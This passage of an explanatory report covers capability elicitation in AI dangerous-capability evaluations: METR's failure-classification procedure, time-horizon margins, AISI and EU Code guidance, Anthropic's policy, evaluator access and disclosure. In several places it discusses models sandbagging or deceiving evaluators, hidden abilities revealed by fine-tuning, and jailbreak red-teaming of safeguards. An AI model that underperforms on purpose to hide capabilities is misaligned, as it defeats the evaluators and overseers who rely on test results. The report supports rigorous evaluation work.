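3. The evaluator improves the training or the scaffold and repeats the practice tasks. This continues until the easily fixed failures are gone and the evaluator has dealt with either every major cause of failure or the top five.
4. The evaluator runs the agent on a separate test set, reads the failed runs, and corrects only certain kinds of failure.
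5. The evaluator reports the score and the reasons for the remaining failures, and declares that any safety margin is large enough.

The fourth step depends on how the evaluator classifies each failure.

| Kind of failure | Example | What happens in the final test |
|---|---|---|
| Spurious: an easy fix would work on almost any task | The scaffold cuts off part of the instructions, or the model refuses on ethical grounds | The evaluator corrects it |
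| Real: there is no obvious fix | The model misunderstands a difficult technical concept | It counts as a failure |
| Trade-off: the obvious fix could cause problems on other tasks | The agent checks every step so carefully that it runs out of tokens | The evaluator may correct it, or try to fix it on the practice tasks and accept any failures that remain |

METR gives three signs that a failure caused by the model's habits is spurious. An attentive person without special knowledge can spot and correct it, GPT-4 could learn to recognise it, and it recurs in the same direction. For example, an agent that always underestimates the difficulty of tasks has a fixable habit, while one that sometimes overestimates and sometimes underestimates it probably has a real weakness.

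How an evaluator classifies failures can change the score substantially. In a hypothetical test, an agent passes 40 of 100 runs, and the evaluator classifies 12 of the failures as spurious and 10 as trade-offs. METR lets the evaluator either count a spurious failure as a success or fix the cause and rerun the task. If the evaluator reruns the 12 and seven pass, the score is 47%. If the evaluator counts all 12 and the 10 trade-offs as successes, the score is 62%.

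METR includes several checks on this freedom. An outside reviewer can read the transcripts and confirm that each remaining failure has a valid explanation. A score that falls after the evaluator excludes or repeats runs suggests manipulation, and a much higher score on the practice tasks than on the test suggests overfitting. METR also suggests running the whole procedure on a password-locked model, since good elicitation should give the same final score with or without the lock.

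METR called its recommendations informed guesses. It had not yet run a full evaluation this way or confirmed that the three kinds of failure behave as it described. METR's *Resources* adds that the procedure takes a lot of labour, and that the score can be too low if an easily fixed weakness never shows up as a specific failure, or too high if the evaluator excuses real failures as spurious.

### From a score to a safety margin

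The example protocol that METR (2024) published with the guidelines turns the test results into a single number. It sorts tasks into levels by how long they take a person. Level 0 covers tasks of 1 to 4 minutes, and the times increase fourfold with each level, up to 64 to 256 hours at level 6. The evaluator averages the success rates within each level and adds the averages to get L. The agent's horizon in hours is then

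H = 4^L / 60.

In one of METR's examples, an agent always succeeds at level 0, succeeds 94%, 80%, 50% and 10% of the time at the next four levels, and never succeeds above that. L is 3.34, so the horizon is about 1.7 hours.

The safety margin adjusts this number for improvements that might come after the test. Adding 0.5 to L doubles the horizon, because 4^0.5 = 2. If an evaluator expects a year of better scaffolds and fine-tuning to add 0.5, the evaluator should compare 3.4 hours, rather than 1.7, with the danger threshold. The right adjustment depends on the decision. A developer that plans to publish the weights has to allow for fine-tuning by other people, while one that plans to train a larger model has to allow for the extra compute.

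METR didn't recommend a size for the margin or a full set of thresholds. It did suggest that a model with a time horizon below one hour was unlikely to pose a substantial risk of catastrophe, which it defined as a risk above 0.1%. This doesn't help in assessing today's leading models, which have longer horizons. METR calculated its later time horizons differently, but even its lowest estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol was 11.3 hours.

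The protocol also covers statistical uncertainty. If a developer has to be 95% confident that its model is below a threshold, and the confidence interval includes the threshold, the evaluator must either rerun all the tasks or treat the model as above the threshold. Anyone who keeps rerunning the tasks has to correct for stopping early, because each rerun is another chance to get a favourable interval by luck.

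METR set the compute budget at no less than twice the cost of paying a person to do the task. If an expert charges $100 an hour, an eight-hour task needs a budget of at least $1,600. AISI's attempts with up to 50 million tokens never cost more than $60, so even that unusually large token limit would be far too small for that task under METR's rule.

At the end, the evaluators declare that they know of no easy way to improve the score dramatically. They don't have to prove that none exists, since a team that tried 100 strategies might find one that works. METR suggests testing the declaration later, by asking another team to beat the score or by comparing the model's eventual performance with the projection. This later testing is the most valuable part of the proposal, because evaluators could use records of past errors to choose the next margin.

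### What official evaluators recommend

The AI Security Institute's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* summarises a checklist that the institute wrote for its own teams. Under the checklist, researchers establish a baseline to measure how much a technique adds, and they run a small pilot study. They also take care to avoid data leakage, where information about the test questions gets into the material used for tuning.

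AISI's researchers report negative results as well as positive ones, to prevent duplicated effort and improve their methods. This also guards against selection bias, since colleagues who heard only about successes might adopt a scaffold that had done well by chance.

The checklist covers prompt design, scaffolds and the repair of obvious failures, but AISI treats the more intuitive parts of elicitation as evolving norms. AISI also varies elicitation to represent different attackers. It might use only simple prompts to represent a lone amateur, and several copies of the model working together to represent a well-funded group.

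AISI belongs to a network of official bodies from nine countries and the EU, which published advice for independent evaluators in July 2026. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* recommends dividing the test items into three sets:

- An exploratory set of two to five items, for reading the model's answers and trying things out by hand
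- A tuning set with 70–80% of the items, for choosing prompts and settings
- An evaluation set with 20–30% of the items, for the final score only

This prevents the selection bias that comes from tuning and scoring on the same questions, but it makes the final score less precise. A quarter of a 200-question benchmark is 50 questions. If the model's true accuracy is 70%, the standard error on those 50 is 6.5 percentage points, compared with 3.2 on all 200. The network calls the percentages a rule of thumb and notes that the absolute number of items matters more. With 5,000 questions, an evaluator could tune on 500 and keep 4,500 for the final score, which would have a standard error of 0.7 points.

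The network tells evaluators not to look at the evaluation set while tuning, but METR's guidelines have the evaluator read failed runs in the final test and correct some of them. Both allow reruns after a software bug, so they disagree mainly about failures caused by the model's habits, such as refusals. METR's approach makes sense if the main danger is underestimating the model. The network's stricter separation gives a better estimate of how the chosen prompt and settings would do on new questions.

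Evaluators should also record the settings they tried and discarded, and explain their final choice. The network's documentation list includes the temperature, the reasoning effort, the company that served the model, the number of trials, and whether safeguards were on or off. Epoch AI found that a reasoning setting had never reached the model, which shows why such records matter. The network recommends comparing early results with the developer's published scores, because a large discrepancy may mean the model is running in a degraded state.

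The advice covers automated capability tests, mostly question-and-answer tests. It excludes agent tests, red teaming and propensity tests, which include some of the tests where elicitation is hardest. The network still expects many of its recommendations to apply to agents.

### The EU Code of Practice

The *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) covers general-purpose AI (GPAI) models whose capabilities create systemic risk, meaning risk that could have a significant effect across the EU. Companies that sign it agree to test these models with "at least a state-of-the-art level of model elicitation". The Code defines the state of the art as the forefront of research, governance and technology, which goes beyond best practice.

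The elicitation has to minimise the risk that evaluators fail to bring out an ability and the risk that the model deceives them, for example by sandbagging. Suggested methods include changing the scaffold, tools and computing budget, improving the prompts and fine-tuning the model. At a minimum, evaluators must "match the model elicitation capabilities of misuse actors" in the scenario they are studying, and must set the model up the way people are expected to use it. If a company plans to sell a coding agent with a browser, testing the model without a browser isn't enough.

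The Code doesn't specify a number of attempts or tokens. This keeps it from becoming outdated, but one company could make ten attempts at each task and another 500, and both could claim to meet the standard. To dispute either claim, an outsider would have to show that a plausible attacker could do more.

The Code's definition of elicitation covers propensities as well as capabilities, and the goal is to measure the full range that a model can probably reach. That goal suits capabilities, but a range of propensities shows how badly a model can behave, not how often it behaves badly in ordinary use. The Code partly addresses this by also requiring external validity, meaning that results should be a reasonable guide to behaviour outside the test.

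Testers also need resources. Signatories agree to provide:

- adequate access to the model, including the version with the fewest safeguards;
- relevant information, such as the system prompt and past test results;
- enough computing power for long and repeated runs;
- engineers who can find bugs and refusals that make the model look less capable than it is;
- enough time, for which the Code gives at least 20 business days as a suitable period in most cases.

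A separate requirement covers safeguards. Signatories have to test them under adversarial pressure, such as jailbreaks and fine-tuning attacks, which is worst-case mode.

Independent external evaluators must also take part, unless the model is similar to one already judged safe or the company can't find anyone qualified after a serious search. What counts as qualified was still under discussion in June 2026, when the European Commission's *Call for participants* (2026) invited experts to a workshop on the subject.

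### Anthropic's policy

METR's *Safety Security Framework*, a sample policy for companies, follows the Code closely. It requires state-of-the-art elicitation and adds safety margins for measurement uncertainty. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is more flexible. The 2023 version set numerical pass marks for tasks. In the version that took effect in July 2026, the company writes that it can't yet give "highly specific advance detail" on which evaluations will show that a model has crossed a risk threshold. Instead, it recommends that developers make a strong argument for safety and commits to publishing its own reasoning in Risk Reports.

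The policy describes some dangerous users in detail, which affects how much elicitation a convincing argument would need. One threshold concerns people with a basic technical background, such as a science degree, who want to make known chemical or biological weapons. Another concerns a team with millions of dollars and recent PhDs from leading universities that wants to develop new ones. Prompts written by a few students would be a poor test of what that team could achieve. Anthropic's recommendations for the industry also consider attackers who steal a model's weights and modify them, so tests for that danger would have to include fine-tuning.

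For worst-case testing, Anthropic also aims to make its internal red team better at finding potential jailbreaks than all the participants in its bug bounty programmes together. Unlike a promise to use the best methods, this goal allows a direct comparison, because both groups can attack the same safeguards and the company can count the jailbreaks each finds. The count is still an imperfect measure, because the most skilled attackers may keep a jailbreak for themselves.

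Relying on arguments has the disadvantage that people can disagree about whether an argument is good enough. Anthropic acknowledges that developers may have very different ideas of what a good risk assessment involves, and it aims to have outsiders review its reports. A numerical threshold set in advance is easier to enforce, but it may turn out to be based on the wrong measure.

### How access limits elicitation

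Evaluators can use only the techniques their access allows. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three degrees of access to a model. The last column of this table relates these degrees to the techniques used in earlier experiments.

| Access | What the evaluator gets | Elicitation it makes possible |
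|---|---|---|
| Black-box | The model's answers, and sometimes its written reasoning, a helpful-only version or a way to turn off safety filters | Prompting, repeated sampling and scaffolds |
| Grey-box | Also token probabilities, control over sampling, fine-tuning on the evaluator's own data and a view of some internal activity | Fine-tuning and more precise measurement of rare answers |
| White-box | Also full access to internal activity and gradients (the signals that guide training), and a free choice of training objective | Activation steering and attacks that use the model's internal workings |

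An evaluator's level of access, black-box or grey-box, can determine whether a test finds a hidden ability. In experiments by Taylor and colleagues, prompting was unreliable, but fine-tuning revealed the hidden ability in every model. An evaluator with only black-box access couldn't have used fine-tuning.

Access to token probabilities can also save time. Suppose a model answers a multiple-choice question directly and picks the right letter 3% of the time. Estimating that figure to within 1 percentage point takes about 1,100 sampled answers, but an evaluator who can see the probabilities can get it from one query. Charnock's team therefore suggests that deeper access could partly make up for a short testing period.

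In practice, testing periods have been very short. According to Charnock and colleagues, external evaluators of Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had about a week. The researchers found no company that had given outsiders more than the Code's 20 business days (four weeks). With three weeks or less, evaluators can usually run existing tests and basic prompts, but they rarely have time to build new scaffolds or repeat failed runs. But over a longer period, the developer may keep changing the model, so the version that outsiders test may differ from the one it releases.

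Developers have sometimes given evaluators other kinds of access or information. OpenAI and Anthropic gave AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, several versions of their safety filters and details of how they worked. OpenAI also assured METR that METR's findings didn't contradict OpenAI's internal results. Charnock and colleagues found no case of external evaluators testing a closed model with white-box access, but they relied on public information and may have missed private arrangements.

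They propose three access levels, which they link to standards in the Code:

- **AL1:** black-box access and basic information, which they regard as current best practice and the minimum under the Code
- **AL2:** grey-box access and more information, which they regard as the state of the art
- **AL3:** white-box access and comprehensive information, which goes beyond the state of the art

AL1 seems too low for a test of dangerous capabilities. It doesn't include fine-tuning, although the Code requires state-of-the-art elicitation, gives fine-tuning as an example and applies the same appendix to external evaluators. If only the company's own staff do the fine-tuning, nobody independent has checked the result most likely to reveal a hidden ability. Charnock and colleagues think companies could provide AL2 today.

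Developers may want to limit evaluators' access because token probabilities can reveal details of a model's architecture, and a malicious evaluator could use a version without refusals to plan an attack. Developers can reduce these risks by keeping the weights on their own servers, letting evaluators work through a restricted interface or on site, and recording what they do.

Since July 2026, European officials have had detailed rules for demanding much deeper access for their own tests. Under the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), a request can cover the source code, the weights, the infrastructure that hosts the model and every level of access the company's employees have. The Commission can also require the company to switch off logging of what the testers do. The regulation doesn't show how often the Commission will use these powers.

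The regulation also lets the Commission set minimum technical requirements, including for how much work the system can process in a given time. Low limits can make elicitation too slow. For example, if a developer allowed only a million tokens a minute, ten attempts at each of 100 tasks, with 50 million tokens per attempt, would take about 35 days, which is longer than the 20 business days suggested in the Code.

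### What developers disclose

Readers of a safety report can judge a low score only if they know how hard the evaluator tried to raise it. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) compares what eight developers disclosed about elicitation in their tests for dangerous capabilities. For five of them (Meta, xAI, DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud), the entry is "Not Mentioned". This means that readers had no description of the elicitation, and the companies may still have done some. The other three companies disclosed the following:

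| Technique | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | GPT-5 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated attempts | 5 on long virology questions | 12 on hacking tasks | 10–50 on hacking tasks, 50 in tests of deceptive behaviour |
| Token or time limits | Flexible token limits in hacking tests | Not listed | 45-minute and 2-hour runs in AI research tests |
| Scaffold | Resets and automatic summaries in a hacking benchmark | Used, but OpenAI didn't specify in which tests | Used in tests of hacking, AI research and deceptive behaviour |
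| Prompting | Revised after studying failures in weapons tests | Used, but OpenAI didn't specify in which tests | Open-ended and multi-turn prompts |
| Version with fewer refusals | Used in weapons tests | Used, but OpenAI didn't specify in which tests | Not listed |

Newer models have since replaced these 2025 models, but the comparison still shows how little a list of techniques reveals about elicitation pressure. If a model succeeds at a hacking task in 5% of independent attempts, its chance of at least one success is 40% with 10 attempts, 46% with 12 and 92% with 50. A reader who knows only that Google made "10–50 attempts" can't tell how many attempts a particular result involved.

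The time limits for Gemini are more informative. Google made 43 runs of 45 minutes or 16 runs of two hours. Each option adds up to about 32 hours, so readers can compare many short attempts with fewer long ones.

Disclosing safeguards is just as important. Charnock and colleagues point out that some developers report only results from models with safeguards, whose refusals can hide an ability. A useful report on a dangerous capability would give the score with and without refusals, along with the scaffold, number of attempts, token limit and any fine-tuning for each test.

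Companies sometimes have good reason to withhold details, since a full transcript of a biological weapons test could be dangerous. Charnock and colleagues cite a 2025 reporting template by McCaslin and colleagues that lets developers describe their methods and results more thoroughly without publishing hazardous information. Publishing the number of attempts or tokens is rarely dangerous, so security is a weak reason to omit it.

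### Comparable tests or maximum effort

A standard test with fixed conditions suits public commitments. METR wanted a protocol that a company could agree to in advance and an outsider could check, with as little subjective judgement as possible. Fixed conditions also make it easier to measure progress from one model to the next.

Criminals don't have to keep to standard evaluation conditions. A developer testing whether its model could help them needs to put at least as much effort into elicitation as they would, even if the result can't be compared with anyone else's.

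The international network advises evaluators to always score every model's answers by the same rules. In its view, whether they should also use the same prompts and settings depends on the question they want to answer. If they want to measure each model's best performance, they can let the final prompts differ and still keep the comparison fair by giving each model the same number of trial prompts, tokens and working hours.

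Unequal elicitation effort matters under the Code of Practice because a company can skip external evaluation for a particular risk if its new model counts as similarly safe to an older one. One condition is that the new model scores no higher than the older one on a set of quick benchmarks. Suppose the older model scored 60% after weeks of tuning and the new one scores 58% with a prompt written in an afternoon. The new model would meet the condition, even though it might reach 70% with the same effort.

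The company must also show that it foresees no materially different dangers and knows of no other differences that would raise the risk. When judging similarity, it must allow for measurement errors with a "sufficiently wide safety margin". Unequal elicitation is one such error, so a company relying on the exemption should either tune both models equally or widen the margin enough to cover the difference.
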